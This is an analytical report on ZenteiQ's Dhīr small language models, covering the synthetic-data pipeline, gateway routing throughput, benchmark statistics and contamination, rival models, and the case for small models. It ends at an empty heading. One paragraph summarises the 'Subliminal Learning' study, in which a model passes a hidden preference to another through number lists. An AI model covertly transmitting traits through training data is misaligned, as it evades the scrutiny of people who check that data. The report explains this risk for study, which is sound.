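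2. The workers expand this material into prompts with several steps. One might ask for the equation for heat flow through a flat wall, then for the temperature difference across a wall 2 cm thick.
3. Language models write candidate reasoning, or worked solutions. With a heat flow of 100 watts per square metre and a conductivity of 0.5 watts per metre per kelvin, the right answer is 100 × 0.02 / 0.5 = 4 kelvin. A candidate that forgets to convert centimetres into metres gets 400.
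4. The pipeline scores each response, and in this example it should give the second candidate a low score.
5. Guardrail checks follow. ZenteiQ has not published its rules, but such checks commonly look for harmful, private or badly formatted text.
6. The data that passes goes to pre-training in MaxText.

The subject lists probably help cover more topics. Without them, a model prompted for thousands of physics problems is likely to repeat common ones, such as blocks sliding down slopes.

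### Why the pipeline was slow

ZenteiQ has a fixed allocation of computing, so generating and checking text leaves less time for pre-training. Sugue reports that accelerators (chips such as GPUs and TPUs) also sat idle when data arrived late. Two problems slowed the pipeline as ZenteiQ prepared to train models with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters.

ZenteiQ ran many copies of its language models on separate servers and assigned requests to them in rotation. Rotation works well if all requests take about the same time, but one prompt may need a 500-token answer and another a 20,000-token derivation. A server that received several long derivations built up a queue, yet it kept getting new requests while other servers had spare capacity. Throughput could vary by as much as half within a single run.

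The servers also repeated a lot of work. Prompts in the same batch shared about 70 to 80 per cent of their instructions and task descriptions. A server that has just processed those instructions can reuse the resulting key-value cache for the next prompt that begins the same way, but the rotation tended to send that prompt to a different server.

Limited memory makes this worse. Suppose ZenteiQ is running 40 batches on eight servers, and each server can store the prompt beginnings for ten batches. If the servers take prompts in rotation, each one receives prompts from all 40 batches and keeps deleting beginnings it will soon need again. If each server handles only five batches, it can store all the beginnings it needs.

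### Routing by queue and by stored text

ZenteiQ put Google's GKE Inference Gateway in front of the servers to assign each request to a server. GKE, or Google Kubernetes Engine, is a service for running software across many machines. The gateway relies on the open-source system llm-d (Lohmeyer and Horgan, 2026, *llm-d 1.0, an open source stack for distributed inference*).

The gateway monitors the length of each server's queue and how full its cache is. It also compares the beginning of each new prompt with the beginnings stored on the servers. When they match, the model can skip the shared part and process only what is new, according to Google Cloud. But sending every similar prompt to the same server would create another long queue. Sugue says the gateway looks for a server with spare capacity and, where possible, picks one that already holds the matching text.

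The reported gain was about fourfold:

| | Rotation | Gateway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second per 1,000 accelerators | 16,964 | 69,114 |
| Tokens per day per 1,000 accelerators | 1.47 billion | 5.97 billion |
| Days for 1,000 accelerators to generate a trillion tokens | 680 | 168 |

The exact ratio is 4.07, and the gains for individual groups of servers ranged from 3.5 to 5.5 times. The daily figures are the rates per second multiplied by 86,400, so they are not separate measurements and are correct only if the servers run without a break. They also include any tokens that later checks reject. If half the tokens failed those checks, generating a trillion usable ones would take 335 days.

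The figures come from ZenteiQ. A Google product manager, Fisayo Feyisetan, repeats them in Sugue's article, but Google Cloud does not appear to have published its own account of the project.

Other tests of the gateway found much smaller gains. Principled Technologies' *Accelerate your generative AI inferencing by choosing Google Kubernetes Engine* (2026) compared it with Amazon's standard load balancer, running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. Google's system produced 7,169 tokens a second, 19 per cent more than Amazon's 6,042. Google Cloud's *New GKE inference capabilities reduce costs, tail latency and increase throughput* advertises up to 40 per cent more throughput from a set of tools that includes the gateway.

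ZenteiQ's gain may be so large because its original system was very inefficient. The original rate works out at only 17 tokens a second per accelerator, and the improved rate at 69. In the test by Principled Technologies, each GPU produced about 900. The comparison is rough, because ZenteiQ may use much larger models to write its data and some of its accelerators may have been busy with scoring, but it suggests that there was a lot of room for improvement.

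Better reuse of stored text can explain only part of the gain. The share of prompt text that servers could reuse rose by 14 percentage points. If it rose from 60 to 74 per cent, for example, the servers would process 26 per cent of the text instead of 40. Even if they did nothing but read prompts, that would make them only about 1.5 times faster. Shorter queues, or other changes made at the same time, probably account for most of the rest.

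### Why generating text costs more than training on it

Even with the gateway, generating text takes much longer than training on it. By the 6 × N × D formula, 1,000 Trilliums running at 21.5 per cent of their peak could train a dense 35-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in about 12 days. ZenteiQ's 1,000 accelerators would need 168 days to generate that many tokens. The accelerators may be a different kind of chip, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

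A model can process tokens faster in training than it can generate them, mainly because the training tokens already exist and can be processed together. A phone reads a prompt faster than it writes an answer for the same reason. In 30 days, 1,000 accelerators could generate about 179 billion synthetic tokens with the gateway, compared with 44 billion before. ZenteiQ therefore probably uses far fewer than a trillion synthetic tokens, or repeats them.

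### Whether Dhīr used the same data

Sugue's article, published three days after Dhīr's release, does not mention either model. It links the pipeline only to the 9B and 35B training schedules, and no other public source establishes whether Dhīr 2B and 5B were trained on the same data.

Some overlap seems likely. Sugue describes ZenteiQ's pre-training as generally dependent on large amounts of reasoning data, and a company with limited computing has good reason to reuse text that takes a lot of computing to produce. But ZenteiQ had already trained the 2B and 5B base models when Ganesan wrote his page, shortly before the release. If ZenteiQ added the gateway after training them, any synthetic text in Dhīr came from the slower version of the pipeline, and there may have been fairly little of it.

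### The risks of synthetic text

A model trained on synthetic text can learn the errors in that text. Scoring reduces this risk, but how much depends on how well the scorer rejects wrong solutions. Suppose 20 per cent of the candidate solutions are wrong, and the scorer accepts 95 per cent of the right ones. If it also accepts 10 per cent of the wrong ones, about 2.6 per cent of the final data is wrong. If it accepts half of the wrong ones, about 12 per cent is wrong.

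ZenteiQ sends its evaluation queries through the same gateway as its prompts, so language models apparently do at least some of the scoring. A language model may well accept a mistake it would have made itself. A numerical solver would be a more independent check on a calculation like the one about the wall, and ZenteiQ has the expertise to build such checks. But Sugue mentions automated evaluation with solvers only as part of the next stage of work, and a solver can't easily judge whether a written explanation makes sense.

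Synthetic text can also be too uniform. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained only on textbook-style synthetic text had notably higher loss in many subjects. ZenteiQ's worked solutions are closer to the textbook-style text, although the seed documents tie them to real sources. Loss is an imperfect measure of their value, because worked solutions might improve a model's problem-solving without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

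Developers have to run experiments to find the right share of synthetic text. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project for training language models, sorted its text by topic and quality, trained about 1,000 small models on different mixtures, and used the results to estimate which mixture would work best. ZenteiQ may not have been able to train that many models with a fixed allocation.

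A less obvious risk is that text can pass on traits no reader would notice in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before, even though the lists never mentioned owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so a model trained from scratch should be less exposed to it. It can still learn opinions and errors stated openly in the text.

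Synthetic text can also contain the answers to benchmark questions, which would inflate a model's scores. Marin removes any document that shares 13 consecutive words with a benchmark answer, which took out 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05 per cent of the original collection. This filter catches copies, but if the model generating the synthetic text was trained on a benchmark question, it could reproduce the problem in different words that the filter would miss. Sugue's description of ZenteiQ's checks does not mention benchmark questions. Testing Dhīr on questions written after its release would avoid the problem, since no version of them could have been in its training data.

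## What the benchmark results show

Neither ZenteiQ nor outside testers appear to have published benchmark scores for Dhīr 2B or Dhīr 5B. ZenteiQ has evidently tested the models, because its product page describes what one evaluation covered, and it said it was releasing evaluation tools with the weights. For now, the best evidence of the models' quality is the weaknesses ZenteiQ discloses and the results of other models of about the same size.

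### The limits ZenteiQ discloses

ZenteiQ's evaluation of how well Dhīr follows instructions covers only English, according to Makhana Mornings. If a teacher asks for five questions on photosynthesis, each under 20 words, with all the answers at the end, a model that knows enough biology to answer them all could still write seven questions or put each answer under its question. If the teacher writes in Hindi or Tamil, the model must also understand and reply in that language, and a good English score is weak evidence that it can.

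Translating an English test would only partly fill the gap. These tests often use rules that a program can check, such as "write in capital letters" or "use at least 300 words". The Hindi and Tamil scripts have no capital letters, and Tamil often expresses in one word what takes several in English, so 300 words of Tamil is a longer text than 300 words of English. Many people also type Hindi in Latin letters or mix it with English, so a model that handles textbook Hindi may do worse with what they type.

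Someone who wants to use Dhīr in Hindi or Tamil could write 50 requests with checkable rules, translate them into English, and count the failures in each language. A test this small would detect a fall in the success rate from 80 per cent to 50, but not from 80 to 75.

Weak factual recall, the other limit ZenteiQ discloses, is normal for small models. *ZGCM-1* (Ren, 2026) starts from the premise that compact models "cannot passively memorize the open web", and its model has 7 billion parameters, more than either Dhīr model. The weakness is probably worse in Hindi and Tamil, because much less text is available in those languages. Dhīr might give the melting point of a solder correctly in English but wrongly in Tamil, and the wrong answer would sound as confident as the right one.

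ZenteiQ advises users to supply reference material and have a person review consequential uses, which is harder for people who don't work in English. The reference text is often available only in English, so the model has to translate as well as find the answer, and it can drop a "not" or change a unit while translating. The reviewer then needs to know the subject and read both languages. A rural clinic or school, where an offline model would be especially useful, may not have anyone who can do this.

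### How tests of these skills work

Developers usually test skills like Dhīr's with public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions marked in a fixed way. The table lists a well-known benchmark for each skill. ZenteiQ may have used others.

| Skill | Benchmark | Typical question | Marking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | A school word problem, such as working out the change from a purchase | The final number must match |
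| Code | HumanEval | A description of a short Python function to write | The code must pass a set of tests |
| Science | GPQA | A graduate-level question with four options | The chosen option must match, so guessing scores about 25% |
| Indian languages | GSM8K-Hindi | A GSM8K problem in Hindi | The final number must match |
| Instruction following | IFEval | A request with a rule, such as "use no commas" | A program checks the rule |

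The number of tries can greatly change a score. Some developers let a model attempt each problem several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and a 10 per cent chance in the other half. It scores about 40 per cent with one try per problem and about 83 per cent with ten. The higher figure is relevant to a programmer who can test all ten answers and keep one that works, but it would mislead a student who asks a science question once and can't tell whether the answer is right.

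Scores also depend on how much text a model is allowed to write before it answers. Many models now work through a problem at length first, which tends to raise their scores in mathematics and code. The delay is minor on a fast server but may be too long on a phone. A useful score table for Dhīr would therefore give the number of tries, the output limit and the precision of the weights, which matters because people will mostly run a compressed version on their phones.

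### MiniCPM5-2B, a rival of about the same size

OpenBMB, a Chinese lab, released MiniCPM5-2B on 7 September 2026, two months before Dhīr. It is a text-only model with 2.52 billion parameters and, like Dhīr, has an Apache 2.0 licence. Its model card, OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 2B*, reports an average score of 53.9, higher than the scores of several larger models. According to eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* (2026), the average covers 34 tests, and the closest larger rival, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, averaged 51.1.

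A breakdown by type of task is more useful than the averages:

| Type of task | Tests won by MiniCPM5-2B | Tests won by Qwen3.5-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 2 | 2 |
| Following instructions | 1 | 2 |
| General knowledge | 0 | 5 |
| Long documents | 1 | 3 |
| Tool use | 3 | 0 |
| Coding agents | 1 | 2 |
| Search agents | 3 | 0 |
| General agents | 4 | 0 |
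| Total | 20 | 14 |

MiniCPM5-2B beat Qwen3.5-4B on all ten tests of tool use, search and general agent work. An agent here is a model that carries out a task in several steps, often by running other programs. MiniCPM5-2B won 10 of the other 24 tests and lost 14. OpenBMB chose the tests, and a different but equally reasonable selection could have put Qwen3.5-4B ahead overall. Any average that ZenteiQ publishes will also depend on the choice of tests. News reports describe Dhīr as a model for answering questions, coding and science, so the agent tests are probably the least relevant to its buyers.

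OpenBMB ran or reproduced most of these results itself, as eWeek points out, but at least one agrees closely with an outside measurement. OpenBMB reports 8.6 per cent for its model on Terminal-Bench v2.1, which tests work through a computer's command line, and the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 9 per cent.

MiniCPM5-2B is a good comparison for Dhīr 2B because the two need similar amounts of memory. They probably differ in speed, because MiniCPM5-2B is a dense model. If Dhīr 2B scored a few points lower but generated text twice as fast, it might still be the better choice for a slow phone. Dhīr 5B is closer to the larger models on OpenBMB's list, such as Qwen3.5-4B and LFM2.5-8B-A1B. LFM2.5-8B-A1B is also a mixture of experts, with about 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active.

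None of the nine task types is specifically about Indian languages. A closer comparison for Hindi speakers is a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the developer eulogik, which covers Hindi, English and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. *Bharat Tiny LLM v3* (2026), a page by the hosting company Featherless, reports a score of over 56 per cent on GSM8K-Hindi. Eulogik started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and added pieces of Hindi words to its vocabulary, which improved the compression of Hindi text by 36.8 per cent. The model's four-bit file is 1.0 GB, slightly smaller than Dhīr 2B's. Anyone with both sets of weights could run GSM8K-Hindi on Dhīr under the same settings. Tamil speakers would still have no comparison, because eulogik's model was not designed for Tamil.

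### Why MiniCPM5-2B has index scores of both 23 and 15

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index and changes the mix from time to time. MiniCPM5-2B scored 23 on version 4.1.1 and 15 on version 4.2. Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to new tests and weightings and warns that the two scores are not directly comparable. OpenBMB publicized the score of 23, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *MiniCPM5-2B*.

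The Artificial Analysis announcement also gives a score of 14, but as an estimate for Qwen3.5 4B on version 4.2 of the index. Anyone who quotes 14 for MiniCPM5-2B may have confused the two models or used a later version. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* already uses version 4.3.2.

Comparing scores from different benchmark versions can reverse a ranking. The smaller MiniCPM5-1B scored 17.9 in May 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), which makes it look better than Dhīr 2B, with its score of 15 from September. But on version 4.3.2, MiniCPM5-1B scores only 9, even in the variant that reasons before answering.

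These are the scores on version 4.2:

| Model | Total parameters | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | about 8 billion | 16 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.5 billion | 15 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 15 (estimate) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 14 (estimate) |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 3 billion | 11 |

Models of similar size can be much further apart on a single test. GDPval-AA v2 compares models on real work tasks and rates them on an Elo scale, as used in chess. Artificial Analysis rates MiniCPM5-2B at 831 and LFM2.5-2.6B, a model of almost exactly the same size, at 204. On a standard Elo scale, the higher-rated model would be expected to win about 97 per cent of direct comparisons. Dhīr's size is therefore a poor guide to its score. Even MiniCPM5-2B would be expected to win only about 27 per cent of comparisons with the human baseline, which is set at 1,000.

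Two other results are relevant to Dhīr's intended work with documents. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, MiniCPM5-2B passed only 1 per cent of the tasks outright, and the much larger gpt-oss-20b passed 2 per cent. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long texts, MiniCPM5-2B scored 59 per cent. Small models can evidently find and combine information in a text but still fail when a professional task has many requirements. Answering one question from a few retrieved passages is easier than either test, so these results don't rule out the factory assistant, but they do suggest caution about asking a small model to write a whole compliance report.

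Reaching these index scores also takes a lot of computation. MiniCPM5-2B generated an average of 19,000 tokens per task, 11,000 of them for reasoning. On a phone with a memory bandwidth of 50 GB a second, a four-bit version of the model, about 1.5 GB in size, could generate at most 33 tokens a second, so an average task would take nearly ten minutes at best. Ling 3.0 Tiny generated 56,000 tokens per task and scored one point higher.

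### Knowing few facts and knowing when to stop

The clearest weakness that Dhīr and MiniCPM5-2B share is factual recall. AA-Omniscience tests this with factual questions. A model gains one point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets zero if it declines to answer. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100.

According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29 per cent of the questions and got 8 per cent of all the questions right, so it must have answered about 21 per cent wrongly. Subtracting the wrong percentage from the right one gives −13, which matches its reported score of −12 apart from rounding. Its success rate on attempted questions was therefore about 28 per cent. Cornelißen takes that rate to be 8 per cent, but this would give a score of about −24.

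Qwen3.5 9B answered 16 per cent of the questions correctly, twice as many as MiniCPM5-2B, but still scored −53, so it must have answered about 69 per cent wrongly. MiniCPM5-2B's tendency to decline questions is probably more useful than Qwen's extra correct answers to someone who uses a model offline and has nothing to check it against.

ZenteiQ acknowledges that Dhīr's recall is weak, but it is unclear whether the models tend to decline or guess when they can't recall a fact. This matters because users soon notice a model that often declines and can give it a reference text, but they may not notice wrong answers until one causes trouble.

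### How large a lead has to be

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that someone could ask, so every score is partly luck. If a model would solve a share p of all problems of a certain kind, and a test contains n of them, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score and its true success rate, p. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 60 per cent has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 164) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. A range of two standard errors on either side of the score contains p about 95 per cent of the time, so the model's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 52 to 68 per cent. Halving the standard error would take four times as many problems.

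Suppose, using invented figures, that Dhīr 5B solved 98 problems (60 per cent) and a rival solved 105 (64 per cent). Both models took the same test, so only the problems that one solved and the other failed help to compare them. Say the rival alone solved 19 and Dhīr alone solved 12. A fair coin tossed 31 times would give a split at least that uneven about 28 per cent of the time, so a four-point lead on this test is very weak evidence that the rival is better.

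The record of 20 wins to 14 for MiniCPM5-2B is weak evidence that either model is better overall. If each test were an independent coin toss, two equally good models would split 34 tests at least that unevenly about 39 per cent of the time. The clustering of wins and losses by type of task is harder to explain by chance. The five losses out of five in general knowledge, for example, are consistent with the independent results on factual recall.

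Some individual leads are also too large to be luck. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to repair a program from a real bug report, eWeek lists 46.4 per cent for MiniCPM5-2B and 33.6 for Qwen3.5-4B. With 500 problems, the standard error of the difference is at most about 3 points, so the 12.8-point lead is real on that test. But on SWE-bench Pro, which tests the same kind of work, Qwen3.5-4B leads by 28.2 to 14.4. The standard error covers only the luck of which questions were drawn, not whether the test measures the skill a buyer cares about.

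### How leaked questions inflate a score

Benchmark questions can leak into training data through ordinary web pages as well as through synthetic text. HumanEval and GSM8K have been public since 2021. People copy the problems and solutions into tutorials, code repositories and forum posts, so a developer who collects web text is likely to collect some of these copies. A model trained on them can then reproduce an answer in the test without being able to solve a similar problem.

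The effect is easy to estimate. If a share c of the questions has leaked, and the model gets a share m of those right and a share p of the rest, its score is

c × m + (1 − c) × p.

Suppose a model can solve half of the problems without having seen them, but 20 per cent have leaked and it gets 95 per cent of those right. Its score is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59. The leak adds nine points, more than twice the standard error on HumanEval. Unlike chance error, this inflation does not shrink when the test has more questions.

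A model that has memorized the answer to an English GSM8K problem may reproduce it when given the same problem in Hindi, and a search for matching English text would miss the Hindi copy. A high score on GSM8K-Hindi could then partly reflect English memorization, and the model might do much worse on new problems in Hindi.

The two SWE-bench results show how hard it can be to identify a leak from scores alone. MiniCPM5-2B falls from 46.4 per cent on Verified to 14.4 on Pro, while Qwen3.5-4B falls only from 33.6 to 28.2. Verified is older, and the designers of Pro chose code that developers were less likely to have in their training data. A leak would produce this pattern, but so would extra training on problems that resemble those in Verified. Pro tasks also tend to be longer, and a smaller model might do less well on them.

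OpenBMB has published MiniCPM5-2B's training datasets along with its weights, as Cornelißen notes, so outsiders can search the data for the test questions. Nobody outside ZenteiQ can check whether Dhīr was trained on test questions unless the company releases the training text or at least reports how much of it overlaps with each benchmark.

Outsiders can still test Dhīr for memorization by changing the benchmark questions. For example, a tester could change a problem about the cost of 12 pens at 15 rupees each to 13 pens at 17 rupees each. A model that can do the calculation should answer 221, while one that has memorized the original may still answer 180. A much lower score on a few hundred altered problems would suggest that the original score came partly from memory. Running MiniCPM5-2B on the same problems, with the same prompts and output limits, would also give a fairer comparison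 than the two developers' separate score tables.

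## Why ZenteiQ built small models, and built them from scratch

Sashikumaar Ganesan, ZenteiQ's founder, defended the Dhīr models' small size by telling IANS that they can run on GPUs, on TPUs, and on phones without a cloud connection. Users can then keep their data on their own devices, which he says improves privacy, security and access.

S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said that companies could use the models in air-gapped environments, and that models made in India strengthen the country's strategic autonomy, roughly its freedom to use AI without depending on foreign suppliers. Webindia123 reports that he also expects smaller models to raise productivity, and that the government will keep supporting their development.

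These are reasons to want a small model, but they don't explain why ZenteiQ chose two and five billion parameters. Ganesan does not seem to have explained the choice in any interview. In *AI for India* (2026), an article in IIT Madras's science magazine Shaastra, he talked instead about BrahmAI, a model for engineering problems that he planned to release in early 2027. BrahmAI is evidently the project that won ZenteiQ its place in the Mission. On his own page, Ganesan lists plans for larger Dhīr models, eventually with trillions of parameters, so he presumably sees 2B and 5B as first steps rather than the best sizes for science.

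Limited computing is the most likely unstated reason. Sugue reports that ZenteiQ works within a fixed allocation, and according to Shaastra the team has only 33 members. Training computation grows in proportion to a model's active parameters, so a fault in the data or code wastes much less of it on a small model than on a large one. The Mission also pays teams as they reach milestones, which gives a company a reason to finish a modest model first. These reasons are inferred, and neither ZenteiQ nor the ministry has confirmed them.

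### When a small model saves money

A model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token when it runs, and about six in training. A developer can often get similar quality from a smaller model by training it on more text, which takes more computation at first but reduces the computation needed for every later answer.

Suppose two models give equally good answers. The smaller has 1 billion active parameters and needed 10 trillion training tokens, while the larger has 3 billion and needed 2 trillion. Training took 6 × 10²² operations for the smaller model and 3.6 × 10²² for the larger, a difference of 2.4 × 10²². When the models are used, the smaller one saves 4 billion operations on every token, so it makes up the difference after 6 trillion tokens.

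At 1,000 tokens per question, counting the prompt and the answer, that is 6 billion questions. A million people each asking 20 questions a day would reach that total in 300 days, but 10,000 engineers asking at the same rate would need about 82 years. The argument therefore works for a national service but is weak for a specialist scientific tool.

ZenteiQ pays nothing when people download the models and run them on their own phones, so the savings from the models' small size go to the users. The company would have a stronger motive to keep the models small if it hosted them itself, because the Mission subsidizes running a model less generously than training one.

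An individual saves little money by running a model locally. Featherless, which hosts eulogik's Hindi model, charges $0.32 for input and $1.60 for output, presumably per million tokens. At those rates, a question with 1,000 tokens of input and 200 of output would cost $0.00064. Someone who asked 20 such questions a day would spend less than five dollars a year, too little to justify buying a phone with more memory. The better reason to run a model locally is that it works without an internet connection.

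### Privacy and air gaps

Running Dhīr on a phone removes one way for data to leave the phone, but others remain. The app may back up conversations to a cloud account, the keyboard may send typed text to its maker, and a thief may take the phone while it is unlocked.

Other small models offer this benefit too. Google promises "absolute offline privacy" for Gemma 4 E2B, a small model for its Pixel phones. At the same event in India, Google demonstrated another version of Gemma that carries out commands such as changing Wi-Fi settings. Such an assistant could put an offline phone back online, so privacy depends as much on its permissions as on where it runs.

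Krishnan's argument about air gaps is a reason to publish weights, but it does little to explain why the models are so small, since Soket's 26-billion-parameter EKA-1 can also run on air-gapped systems. EKA-1 covers all 22 scheduled Indian languages, compared with Dhīr's ten. Soket's chief executive told IANS that the company tailored EKA-1 to banking, financial services and cybersecurity.

Krishnan also assumes that network restrictions are an important reason Indian businesses have been slow to adopt AI. That may be true of banks and defence suppliers. But if many companies have held back because AI's answers were unreliable, a small offline model will not change their minds.

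### Which phones can run them

The best argument for the small size is that a model as large as EKA-1 does not fit on a phone. Dhīr 2B should fit on a phone with 8 GB of memory, but many cheap phones have less.

An earlier version of eulogik's model is small enough for a phone that costs Rs 8,000 (roughly $90), its developer says in Hugging Face's *Bharat-Tiny-LLM*. Phones at that price usually have about 4 GB of memory. If an app can use a quarter of that, as in the rule of thumb for 8 GB phones, it gets 1 GB. Eulogik's 828 MB file would barely fit, and Dhīr 2B's 1.21 GB file would not.

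The model would also run more slowly on a cheap phone. The developer reports about 57 tokens a second on a Mac Mini M4, a desktop computer with a memory bandwidth of 120 GB a second. A cheap phone may have a bandwidth of about 17 GB a second. If memory bandwidth limits the speed on both, the phone would produce about 8 tokens a second, which is slow but usable for a short answer.

There appears to be no estimate of how many phones in India could run either Dhīr model. Speech is another obstacle, besides memory. According to Shaastra, most Indian users talk to their phones instead of typing, and may switch languages mid-sentence. Dhīr handles only text, so a voice assistant would need one program to recognize speech and another to produce it, and both would use memory that Dhīr needs. The recognizer can also transcribe a part number incorrectly before the question reaches Dhīr.

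An employer or school that buys devices for the purpose can avoid much of this by choosing phones or tablets with enough memory. At least at first, ZenteiQ will probably reach people more easily through these devices than through the phones they already own.

### How many facts fit in two billion parameters

The clearest drawback of a small model is that it can store fewer facts. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a model can store at most about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

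They measured this by inventing people and giving each one a random birth date, birthplace, university, employer and so on. Because they had generated the facts, they knew exactly how much information the training text contained. For example, a birth date chosen from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years has 67,200 possible values, so it takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. They then trained models of different sizes on biographies of these people and calculated how much of the information each had learned.

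At two bits per parameter, a model with two billion parameters could hold 4 billion bits, or about 250 million such dates. That would be enough for most purposes, but the models reached that rate only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times. After 100 exposures, they stored about one bit per parameter. Most specialist facts appear far less often than that in ordinary text.

Their other findings are also relevant to Dhīr:

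- Storing the parameters with eight bits each did no harm, but with four bits the capacity fell to about 0.7 bits per parameter. At that rate, a two-billion-parameter model would hold about 88 million dates.
- A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used only 8.8 per cent of its parameters for each token, yet its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of a dense model with the same total.
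- When seven out of eight training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts fell about twentyfold for facts that the model had seen 100 times. Labelling each text with its source recovered much of the loss.

The result for mixtures of experts supports ZenteiQ's design. By this estimate, Dhīr 5B could store about as many facts as a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters, while doing much less computation per token. The four-bit result is more worrying, because phones need the compressed version. But that result dates from 2024 and used a simple method of rounding the parameters. Developers have since improved these methods, and some train models to tolerate the rounding, so Dhīr may lose much less.

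In 2025 John Morris and colleagues found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models memorizing random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. The two results are compatible, since reciting a string is easier than using a fact to answer a question in new words. We can't use either figure to calculate how many useful facts Dhīr stores, because it also has to store the grammar and vocabulary of eleven languages and how to write code.

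The ratio between two models' capacities is safer to use than either figure. EKA-1 has about 13 times as many parameters as Dhīr 2B, so it should have room for roughly 13 times as much knowledge if Soket trained it equally well. Including a manual with the question can give Dhīr facts it lacks, but a model also needs background knowledge to understand the manual.

### Long tasks

Small models also tend to fall behind on tasks with many steps, where a single mistake can ruin the result. Ganesan describes one such task in Shaastra. An engineer designing a battery wants to know how the temperature is distributed in ten scenarios, each of which takes at least ten simulations. Ganesan wants a model that decides which simulations to run, runs them, and compares the results while the engineer waits five or ten minutes.

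That is about 100 simulations. If a model sets up each one correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting all 100 right. At 97 per cent, the chance falls to 5 per cent. A small difference in accuracy on short questions can therefore become a large one on a long job. Automatic checks would help, because a solver can reject some bad inputs and the model can try again.

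Coding results show a similar gap. Dhīr's rival MiniCPM5-2B scored 14.4 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had reported 55.6 per cent for the much larger GPT-5.2. The two developers may have used different tools and limits, but such differences are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. Comparable tests of long scientific tasks are harder to find for models of Dhīr's size.

Some developers dispute how much size matters. According to ProPakistani's *Small On-Device AI Model Beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5* (2026), Zyphra says its ZAYA1-8B is competitive with GPT-5-High on benchmarks, although it has only 760 million active parameters. This is good evidence that a model can reason well with little computation per token. But reasoning benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained problems, which don't require many obscure facts or hours of work in someone else's code. ZAYA1-8B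 also has over 8 billion total parameters, so at Dhīr 2B's level of compression it would take up nearly 5 GB.

A company that runs a two-billion-parameter model on Qualcomm's phone chips gives a similar threshold in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Running BitNet on Qualcomm Hexagon with custom 1.58 kernels*, arguing that models need roughly 8 billion parameters to work out what a user needs and call the right tools on their own. That is one company's judgement, and MiniCPM5-2B's good results on tool use suggest that the threshold is falling. Still, ZenteiQ's planned 9B and 35B models look much better suited to Ganesan's battery example than the two it has released.

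### The case for adapting an existing model

ZenteiQ could have taken someone else's open model and trained it further on scientific text and Indian languages. Eulogik did this with Alibaba's Qwen models. According to Hugging Face, the developer trained the earlier version on 376,000 Hinglish conversations, using a $750 Mac Mini.

If those conversations averaged 200 tokens, the training took about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 90,000 times fewer than the estimate for pre-training Trinity Nano. The developer needed so little computation because Alibaba had already pre-trained the base model. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model behind eulogik's current version, that comes to 3.7 × 10²³ operations, more than twice the estimate for EKA-1. An individual with a good base model can thus start with more pre-training than Soket managed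 with government support.

Adaptation can also give better results. According to the US National Academies, models of physical systems often do better when developers train them on a broad range of physics and then adapt them to a new problem than when developers train them from scratch on one narrow field. This finding is about models that predict things like weather, so it applies more directly to BrahmAI than to Dhīr. It is also compatible with ZenteiQ's approach, since a company can train its own broad model from scratch and then adapt it.

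Other evidence favors building from scratch. PNNL (2025), a US government laboratory, notes that general models often do worse on scientific text because the vocabulary differs, for example in molecular chemistry. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 1* makes a similar point about Indian scripts. A developer who starts from scratch can design the vocabulary for Hindi, Tamil and chemical formulas.

But adaptation can fix part of this. Eulogik achieved its 36.8 per cent improvement in compression by adding only 300 pieces of Hindi words. If that means 36.8 per cent fewer tokens, the model can write the same Hindi text about 1.6 times faster. The improvement was smaller, at 18 per cent, for text that mixes Hindi and Hinglish. A model for ten languages would also need additions for several more scripts.

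Research on Indian languages does not settle the dispute. A Hindi model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained from scratch, beat multilingual models of about the same size. Other researchers improved existing models' Hindi through further training alone, without making their English worse. The most useful test would be to adapt a Qwen model of similar size with ZenteiQ's data and compare it with Dhīr, but ZenteiQ does not appear to have published such a comparison.

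### Control, licences and skills

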